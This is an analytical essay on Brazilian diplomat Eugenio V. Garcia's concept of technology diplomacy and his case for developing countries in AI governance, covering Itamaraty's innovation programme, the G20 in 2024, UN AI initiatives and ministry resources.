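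In their own account, technology diplomacy has two main features. It keeps changing because the technology does, and it is "polylateral", meaning that states deal with companies, experts and other groups as well as with each other. Garcia had already included all these participants, so the second feature mostly adds detail. They also connect each kind of diplomacy with a kind of power. Digital diplomacy depends on controlling and spreading information, science diplomacy on expert knowledge, and technology diplomacy on "innovation power", the ability to create, regulate and use new technologies.

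This addition helps explain why a government might want an envoy in California as well as an embassy in Washington. It fits Denmark and the European Union, which try to influence technology through rules, better than it fits a country with few technology companies and little influence over regulation elsewhere. For such a country, the main purpose of technology diplomacy may be to acquire the power that the definition assumes it already has.

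Vera (2026) states that purpose explicitly in *Geopolitics and Technology*, a paper for Spain's Fundación Carolina. She reviews definitions going back to a 1989 book by Glenn Schweitzer, who had been the first science officer at the US embassy in Moscow, so the term was in use long before Denmark appointed its ambassador. She thinks some definitions are too broad to show which activities count, while others focus too much on digital technology or the concerns of rich countries. She discusses a later article by Garcia rather than his 2022 definition, but her objections can still be tested against that definition.

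Vera's complaint about breadth applies to Garcia's definition, because it names subjects and participants but no activities. Her complaint about digital technology applies less, since he includes semiconductors and synthetic biology, although the word "emerging" leaves out older technologies that a poor country may still need. Her complaint about rich countries' concerns applies to the definition, which doesn't mention development at home, though Garcia's essay does. Vera would add a separate category for building up a country's own technology through agreements to transfer knowledge, finance or foreign investment. Garcia's definition would cover negotiations for a semiconductor factory, but it would not distinguish them from a discussion about online privacy.

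### Is the definition too broad?

The definition excludes border treaties and disputes over coffee tariffs unless they involve a new technology. It is much looser about who takes part. Two companies from different countries could meet its wording by discussing an AI standard with no diplomat present. ASPI's guide takes a similar view, counting companies' own work with governments as technology diplomacy.

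The limits on subject matter may also weaken. Rauchbauer expects that all diplomacy will soon have to be technology diplomacy. If he is right, the term will no longer describe a distinct kind of work. A trade negotiator who has to discuss AI in farming would be a technology diplomat, and so would a consular officer dealing with digital passports.

A more immediate problem is that Garcia includes e-diplomacy in technology diplomacy, but his definition is too narrow to cover it. He defines technology diplomacy as relations and negotiations on technological issues, and a consulate that posts its opening hours on Instagram is using technology without discussing it with anyone. He could solve the problem by excluding e-diplomacy, because using a digital tool does not change the subject of a negotiation. Bjola and Kornprobst partly do this by treating the use of digital tools as a separate field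 that can overlap with technology diplomacy.

The definition works well as a job description. Garcia had to deal with companies, researchers and other governments on whatever new technology came up, and a narrow list would soon have been out of date. The definition is less useful for counting technology diplomats or comparing their results, because two researchers could apply it in good faith and reach very different totals. Garcia (2025), in *Technology for Whom and for What?*, calls it one of several possible definitions, and in the original essay he expected usage to settle the matter.

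### Writing on AI from the post

In his earlier work on autonomous weapons, Garcia argued that poorer countries should take part in decisions about AI. In San Francisco he extended this argument to technology in general. He addressed these countries directly in "AI Diplomacy: Five Recommendations to Developing Countries" (2022), and followed it with "AI Risk and Global Order" (2023).

Garcia told Cheney in 2022 that differences between national approaches would probably hinder global rules. He therefore wanted more countries to have technology diplomats, and wanted those diplomats to coordinate with one another. He wanted the United Nations to give them a place to exchange information, discuss norms and set standards. He also urged poorer countries to push for a meaningful Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on shared principles for digital technology. UN members adopted the compact in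 2024 as a nonbinding declaration. Many of the companies and governments with the most influence over technology remain reluctant to accept binding rules.

Garcia's two proposals may compete for the same money. A government that can afford only one more diplomat has to choose between Silicon Valley, where it can learn what companies are planning, and Geneva or New York, where states negotiate the rules. Ittelson and Rauchbauer suggest that small and developing countries use structures others have already set up. This would save money, but a country that depends on another government's office may find it harder to raise its own concerns.

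In All Tech Is Human's interview *How Eugenio V Garcia is Helping to Co-Create a Better Tech Future*, Garcia said that technology diplomats have to be "bilingual" so that they can explain policy to engineers and technology to policymakers. The companies in the DiploFoundation study complained that diplomats often did not understand how policy affects the development of technology, or how new technology should affect policy at an early stage.

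Garcia also guest-edited the seventh issue of *CEBRI-Journal*, on technology and international politics, including the digital infrastructure that connects countries. Its contributors include the diplomat Tatiana Carvalho Teixeira, the UNESCO researcher Lutiana Barbosa and Antonio Jorge Ramalho, a professor of international relations at the University of Brasília. The issue brought Brazilian authors into a field where, as Garcia often complained, most of the discussion came from richer countries.

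## Technology policy in Brasília and the case for developing countries

After San Francisco, Garcia became director of Itamaraty's Department of Science, Technology, Innovation and Intellectual Property. The exact date is unclear, but he was still in California in 2023 and had the title by 17 April 2025, when he was a listed speaker at a Harvard conference, DRCLAS's *Artificial Intelligence in Brazil Panel Series* (2025). The last dated source that calls him director describes a talk he gave on 12 May 2025 to ABES, a Brazilian association of software companies. Whether he still held the post in late 2026 is uncertain.

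The science and technology department still existed in April 2026, when a decree in the Diário Oficial da União (2026), the government gazette, set out the ministry's senior and advisory posts. The decree gave the department eight posts: a director, three heads of division, one technical adviser and three assistants. The trade promotion department in the same secretariat had 13. Both departments may also have staff who do not hold such posts.

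Garcia told ABES that one of his first problems in Brasília was coordinating the parts of Itamaraty that dealt with digital questions, then the ministries of industry, finance, management and science, and regulators such as the telecommunications agency, Anatel. He welcomed the revival of an interministerial committee on digital transformation, because he wanted the government to agree on what part digital matters should play in foreign policy.

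### Innovation diplomacy

In the same talk, Garcia said that Brazil's innovation diplomacy built on Denmark's idea and centred on economic, social and technological development. The posts abroad were to promote Brazilian technology, attract investment and help start-ups expand.

The programme grew from six activities in 2017 to 182 in 2024, according to the Ministério das Relações Exteriores' *Relatório Programa Diplomacia da Inovação 2024* (2025). The ministry reasons that foreigners underestimate what Brazil can produce, and that the country loses sales, investment and skilled people as a result. Most of the work is modest. In 2024 the posts held 43 seminars and conferences, wrote or updated 23 guides to centres of innovation, and organised 11 start-up missions.

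Itamaraty's report lists 64 SECTECs, the technology sections at Brazil's posts abroad. Garcia told ABES there were 65, a difference that one new section would explain. The locations matter more for his argument, since Europe has 24 of the sections and Africa has two, in Pretoria and Luanda. Africa also had only about 1.5% of the activities in 2024, although one of that year's six "innovation day" events was in Kenya, which has no section.

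This distribution makes sense for a programme seeking investors and customers. It is less suited to the aim Garcia sets out in his writing, that developing countries coordinate their positions on technology. A section in Barcelona, the busiest post in 2024, can introduce a Brazilian company to European buyers but can do little to build a common position with Ghana or Indonesia.

There is also little evidence of results. Six start-ups went to the Viva Technology fair in Paris and made an average of 18 business contacts each, worth more than $4 million in "opportunities" according to the report. The report does not include the number of contacts that became contracts. A trade fair in Barcelona had a firmer result, with two of the three Brazilian companies there winning places in an innovation programme run by the Basque Country.

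Itamaraty approved 263 activities for 2025, about a quarter of them on artificial intelligence. In 2024, AI was the main subject of 5.5% of activities. The figures are not fully comparable, because the 2025 categories overlap and the ministry prioritized AI when choosing proposals.

### "Competitive and open" digital sovereignty

Garcia told ABES that technology had become politicised, and he named three pressures on the international order: "deglobalization", the turn towards protectionism and closed economies; "dedemocratization", the rise of illiberal politics and the splits between blocs of countries; and "demultilateralization", the weakening of organisations such as the UN. He wanted Brazil to resist all three by openly defending globalization, democracy and multilateralism.

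He also wanted Brazil to have digital sovereignty, which usually means a country's control over its own data, infrastructure and digital rules. His version is "competitive and open": Brazil would build its own capabilities through international cooperation and partnerships, without closing its market or trying to make everything itself. Many governments, by contrast, use the term to justify keeping foreign suppliers out. Garcia cited the government's AI plan and a supercomputer it intended to buy as examples of national strategy.

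This was a welcome message for a trade association, but Garcia also had a practical reason for it, since openness is partly a necessity. In his 2025 article, he accepts that full digital sovereignty requires domestic capabilities and money, and that only a few middle-income countries could carry out a comprehensive strategy without outside help.

His description does not settle how much dependence is too much. Queiroz (2026), in *Governo já opera mais de 300 sistemas de IA*, reports that Serpro, the state data-processing company, is preparing a Brazilian government cloud that may continue to use foreign technology. That could count as open sovereignty or as ordinary dependence. A reasonable test is whether public services could keep running if the foreign supplier withdrew or sharply raised its prices. Even if the government owned the servers, it could not fully control data it did not know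 it had. Queiroz reports that the federal government uses more than 300 AI systems but has not finished cataloguing its databases.

### "Technology for Whom and for What?"

Garcia made his fullest case for developing countries in an article that the journal *Global Policy* accepted in March 2025. The byline includes his department, but the argument is his own, not a statement of Brazilian policy.

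Garcia argues that technology is not neutral, because the people who design it build in their own values and assumptions. A few countries and mostly private companies lead the work on AI, and he writes that software made by and for English speakers has dominated generative AI. Developing countries supply data, raw materials and badly paid workers to label the data, then receive products that may not suit local needs. He concludes that developing countries should support research on AI "that speaks their language".

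The language example partly supports him. Companies have a commercial reason to serve the many speakers of Portuguese or Hindi, but much less reason to serve languages whose speakers are few and have little money. Public research is easiest to justify for those smaller languages.

He then describes how diplomats and scholars usually discuss technology. Denmark wanted to bring a European view, based on human rights and democratic values, to American companies. Garcia says technology diplomacy in the San Francisco Bay Area at first attracted like-minded countries worried about authoritarian governments. As a typical example of the same outlook, he cites Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, about the contest between the United States and China over data, computing power, talent and institutions.

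Garcia doesn't deny that the United States and China are competing, but he complains that the contest leaves out what most countries need, such as reliable electricity, an affordable connection or trained people. The contest can also hurt these countries directly. Many African and South-East Asian countries have turned to China for affordable 5G networks, and he warns that moving too close to China could lead to American sanctions or the loss of access to American markets and technology.

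Rivalry can also help a poor country, though Garcia treats it almost entirely as harmful. The Chinese networks in his example were cheap and came with investment, and a government that has two powers competing for its business can ask each for better terms.

Political systems are also difficult to set aside when the subject is surveillance or disinformation. A democratic government may want rules that protect critics of the state, while an authoritarian one may want rules that help silence them. Garcia told ABES that Brazil should defend democracy. He can hold that view and still refuse to make democracy a condition for joining a negotiation, but an agreement that satisfies both kinds of government may be too vague to protect anyone.

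His main diplomatic conclusion from this is that agreements among like-minded countries are unlikely to become global frameworks if they ignore the interests of other countries. Powerful states may also reject rules they had no part in writing.

Brazil is itself a partial counterexample. Its 2018 data protection law closely follows the European Union's regulation, which Brazil had no part in negotiating. Rules can spread because companies want a single standard or because legislators find a ready-made text useful. Garcia's claim is more convincing as a claim about legitimacy, which is how he puts it near the end of the article. A country that copies a foreign rule accepts it without having had the chance to add what it needed.

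### The G20 in 2024

Garcia uses Brazil's presidency of the G20, the forum of major economies, as a worked example. The country holding the presidency has considerable influence over the agenda. Under Brazil, the digital economy working group had four priorities: information integrity, connectivity, digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as electronic identity and payments) and AI. Brazil's presidency was also the first in which the African Union took part as a full member.

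On AI, Garcia lists the questions that he thinks international talks should address for developing countries, citing an internal note of the working group:

- A small group controls most of the capacity, datasets and infrastructure.
- Developing countries need access to AI and a chance to contribute to it.
- Systems that people use worldwide should reflect different languages, cultures and places.
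- AI should help to include people and reduce poverty.
- Countries should cooperate to share knowledge, train people and adapt systems to local conditions.

The example shows that a developing country can get such questions onto the agenda of the world's largest economies, though a G20 presidency lasts only a year. Garcia reports priorities and questions but no commitments of money or computing power, so the example is not evidence that those economies changed anything as a result.

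*Takeaways from the São Paulo Seminar on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Pita Costa, Crnko and colleagues, 2026) makes recommendations for Brazil and Latin America after Brazil's G20 presidency. Its eight guiding principles include transparency, accountability, risk-based regulation and international cooperation, but none deals specifically with who owns the computing infrastructure, the first item on Garcia's list.

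### Would anyone share the computers?

Garcia's most ambitious remedy is to put research facilities, cloud services or supercomputers under "multilateral jurisdiction". A partnership between governments and companies would give experts from developing countries access to them. He also suggests that future international institutions run programmes on the peaceful uses of AI, with local ownership of the research.

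CERN, the European physics laboratory, is a precedent, since governments there pay jointly for machines that none of them wanted to build alone. But particle physics has little immediate commercial or military value, whereas advanced computing has a great deal of both. The United States already restricts exports of the best AI chips and would be unlikely to let an international body decide who may use them.

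Companies might be easier to persuade, because giving researchers free time on a cloud service can win future customers. That would help the researchers, but the company could end the offer at any time. Multilateral jurisdiction would have to mean that someone other than the owner and the host country decides who gets access. The article does not explain who would pay, where the machines would be or how users would take turns.

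The proposal is much more plausible on a small scale. Researchers at a regional computing centre could adapt existing models to local languages, or study crops and diseases, without trying to match the largest private data centres. AI would still be concentrated in a few hands, but the centre would meet some of the needs Garcia describes. This approach also fits his advice that developing countries start with a few small projects and build on those that work.

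### The United Nations and AI in 2025 and 2026

Garcia thinks the UN is the best place to make global rules because nearly every country belongs to it. He praises the 2024 Global Digital Compact and says developing countries took an active part at every stage of the negotiations.

Garcia acknowledges a "crisis of confidence in international institutions" and says that countries agree on some broad principles but on little about how to apply them. Standards, institutions and legal instruments are all missing. He also accepts that the existing patchwork of digital bodies sometimes weakens the case for using the UN.

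Since Garcia wrote the article, there has been more progress on the forum he wanted than on the rules. The UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, and the UN launched it on 25 September. Brazil's foreign ministry published the statement the country made at the launch meeting. Every member state can take part in the Dialogue, as Garcia wanted. But it is a forum for discussion that cannot bind anyone, and it does not give poor countries any computing power.

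The leading powers disagree about going further. In July 2025, under Brazil's presidency, the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, adopted a statement that put the UN at the centre of AI governance. In September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. As long as that is American policy, a binding UN agreement would leave out the country where many of the leading AI companies are based.

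President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva again supported UN-led AI governance at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. ANBA's *Brazil’s Lula calls for UN-led AI governance* (2026) reports that he mentioned a Chinese plan for an AI cooperation organisation focused on developing countries and the Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of the G7, but said that neither could replace the universality of the UN. He called for governance that was "multilateral, inclusive, and development-oriented".

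This is close to Garcia's position, but it is not evidence that he influenced the speech. Brazilian diplomacy has long supported the UN, and other officials could easily have written the same words. Lula also put more emphasis on negotiation among states, while Garcia aims for "co-governance" in which companies and civil society take part too.

The Chinese plan is awkward for both of them. Garcia argues that rules must take account of development to win broad support, and China, a leading power, was offering developing countries an organisation of their own. If China also offered equipment and training, some of these countries might prefer that organisation to a UN forum that offers only talks.

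### Can foreign ministries afford it?

Garcia's advice to individual governments is more practical. He suggests that foreign ministries:

- appoint a technology ambassador or envoy with a global mandate, who also keeps close ties with researchers and companies at home;
- keep a core team of diplomats and experts at headquarters, and post others to the embassies, consulates and international organisations where they are most useful;
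- write a foreign policy strategy for technology that the whole government can follow.

He takes this list from a 2022 guide by Erzse and Garson for the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation in London, and adds that governments should first check whether existing offices could do the job. He also wants diplomats to learn the basic language of engineers from the start of their careers, and suggests that international organisations help with training.

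Itamaraty moved partly in this direction in September 2026, when new internal rules divided its technology work in two, according to *O plano do Itamaraty para o xadrez global das big techs* (Silva, 2026). A Division of Digital Themes now coordinates Brazil's position in the G20, BRICS and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, while trade negotiations are handled separately. The April decree had already made a new economic department responsible for coordinating Brazil's overall participation in the G20 and BRICS.

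A specialised division resembles the core team that Garcia recommended, but this does not show that he had anything to do with it. The split could make coordination harder. For example, trade negotiators and digital policy specialists both deal with whether a country may require companies to store data within its borders, and they may disagree.

Money is a problem even for Brazil, which has one of the larger diplomatic networks among developing countries. Chade (2026), in *Itamaraty vive atrasos e diplomatas pedem a Lula modernização da chancelaria*, reports that the diplomats' union asked Lula in late November to modernise the ministry and give it enough resources for an ambitious foreign policy. Housing allowances for staff abroad were late again, and repeated delays had already led the union's members to approve a strike warning. The innovation programme also has to limit its spending.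 Of the activities that Itamaraty approved for 2025, 71% were to cost it nothing, and 79% of the proposals named a partner organisation.

A poorer ministry would struggle to follow all of Garcia's advice. It has fewer diplomats to spare, and private companies can pay more for people who understand technology. Diplomats also change posts every few years, so a ministry with a single specialist may lose most of its expertise when that person moves on. Garcia acknowledges that the money will not be there unless political leaders make technology a priority, and he tells developing countries to be realistic about their goals.

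Such a ministry should probably write its strategy first, because doing so costs little and would show whether an envoy is worth the expense. A government that mainly needs cheaper internet connections might get more from one well-trained official negotiating with telecommunications companies at home than from a technology ambassador in California.
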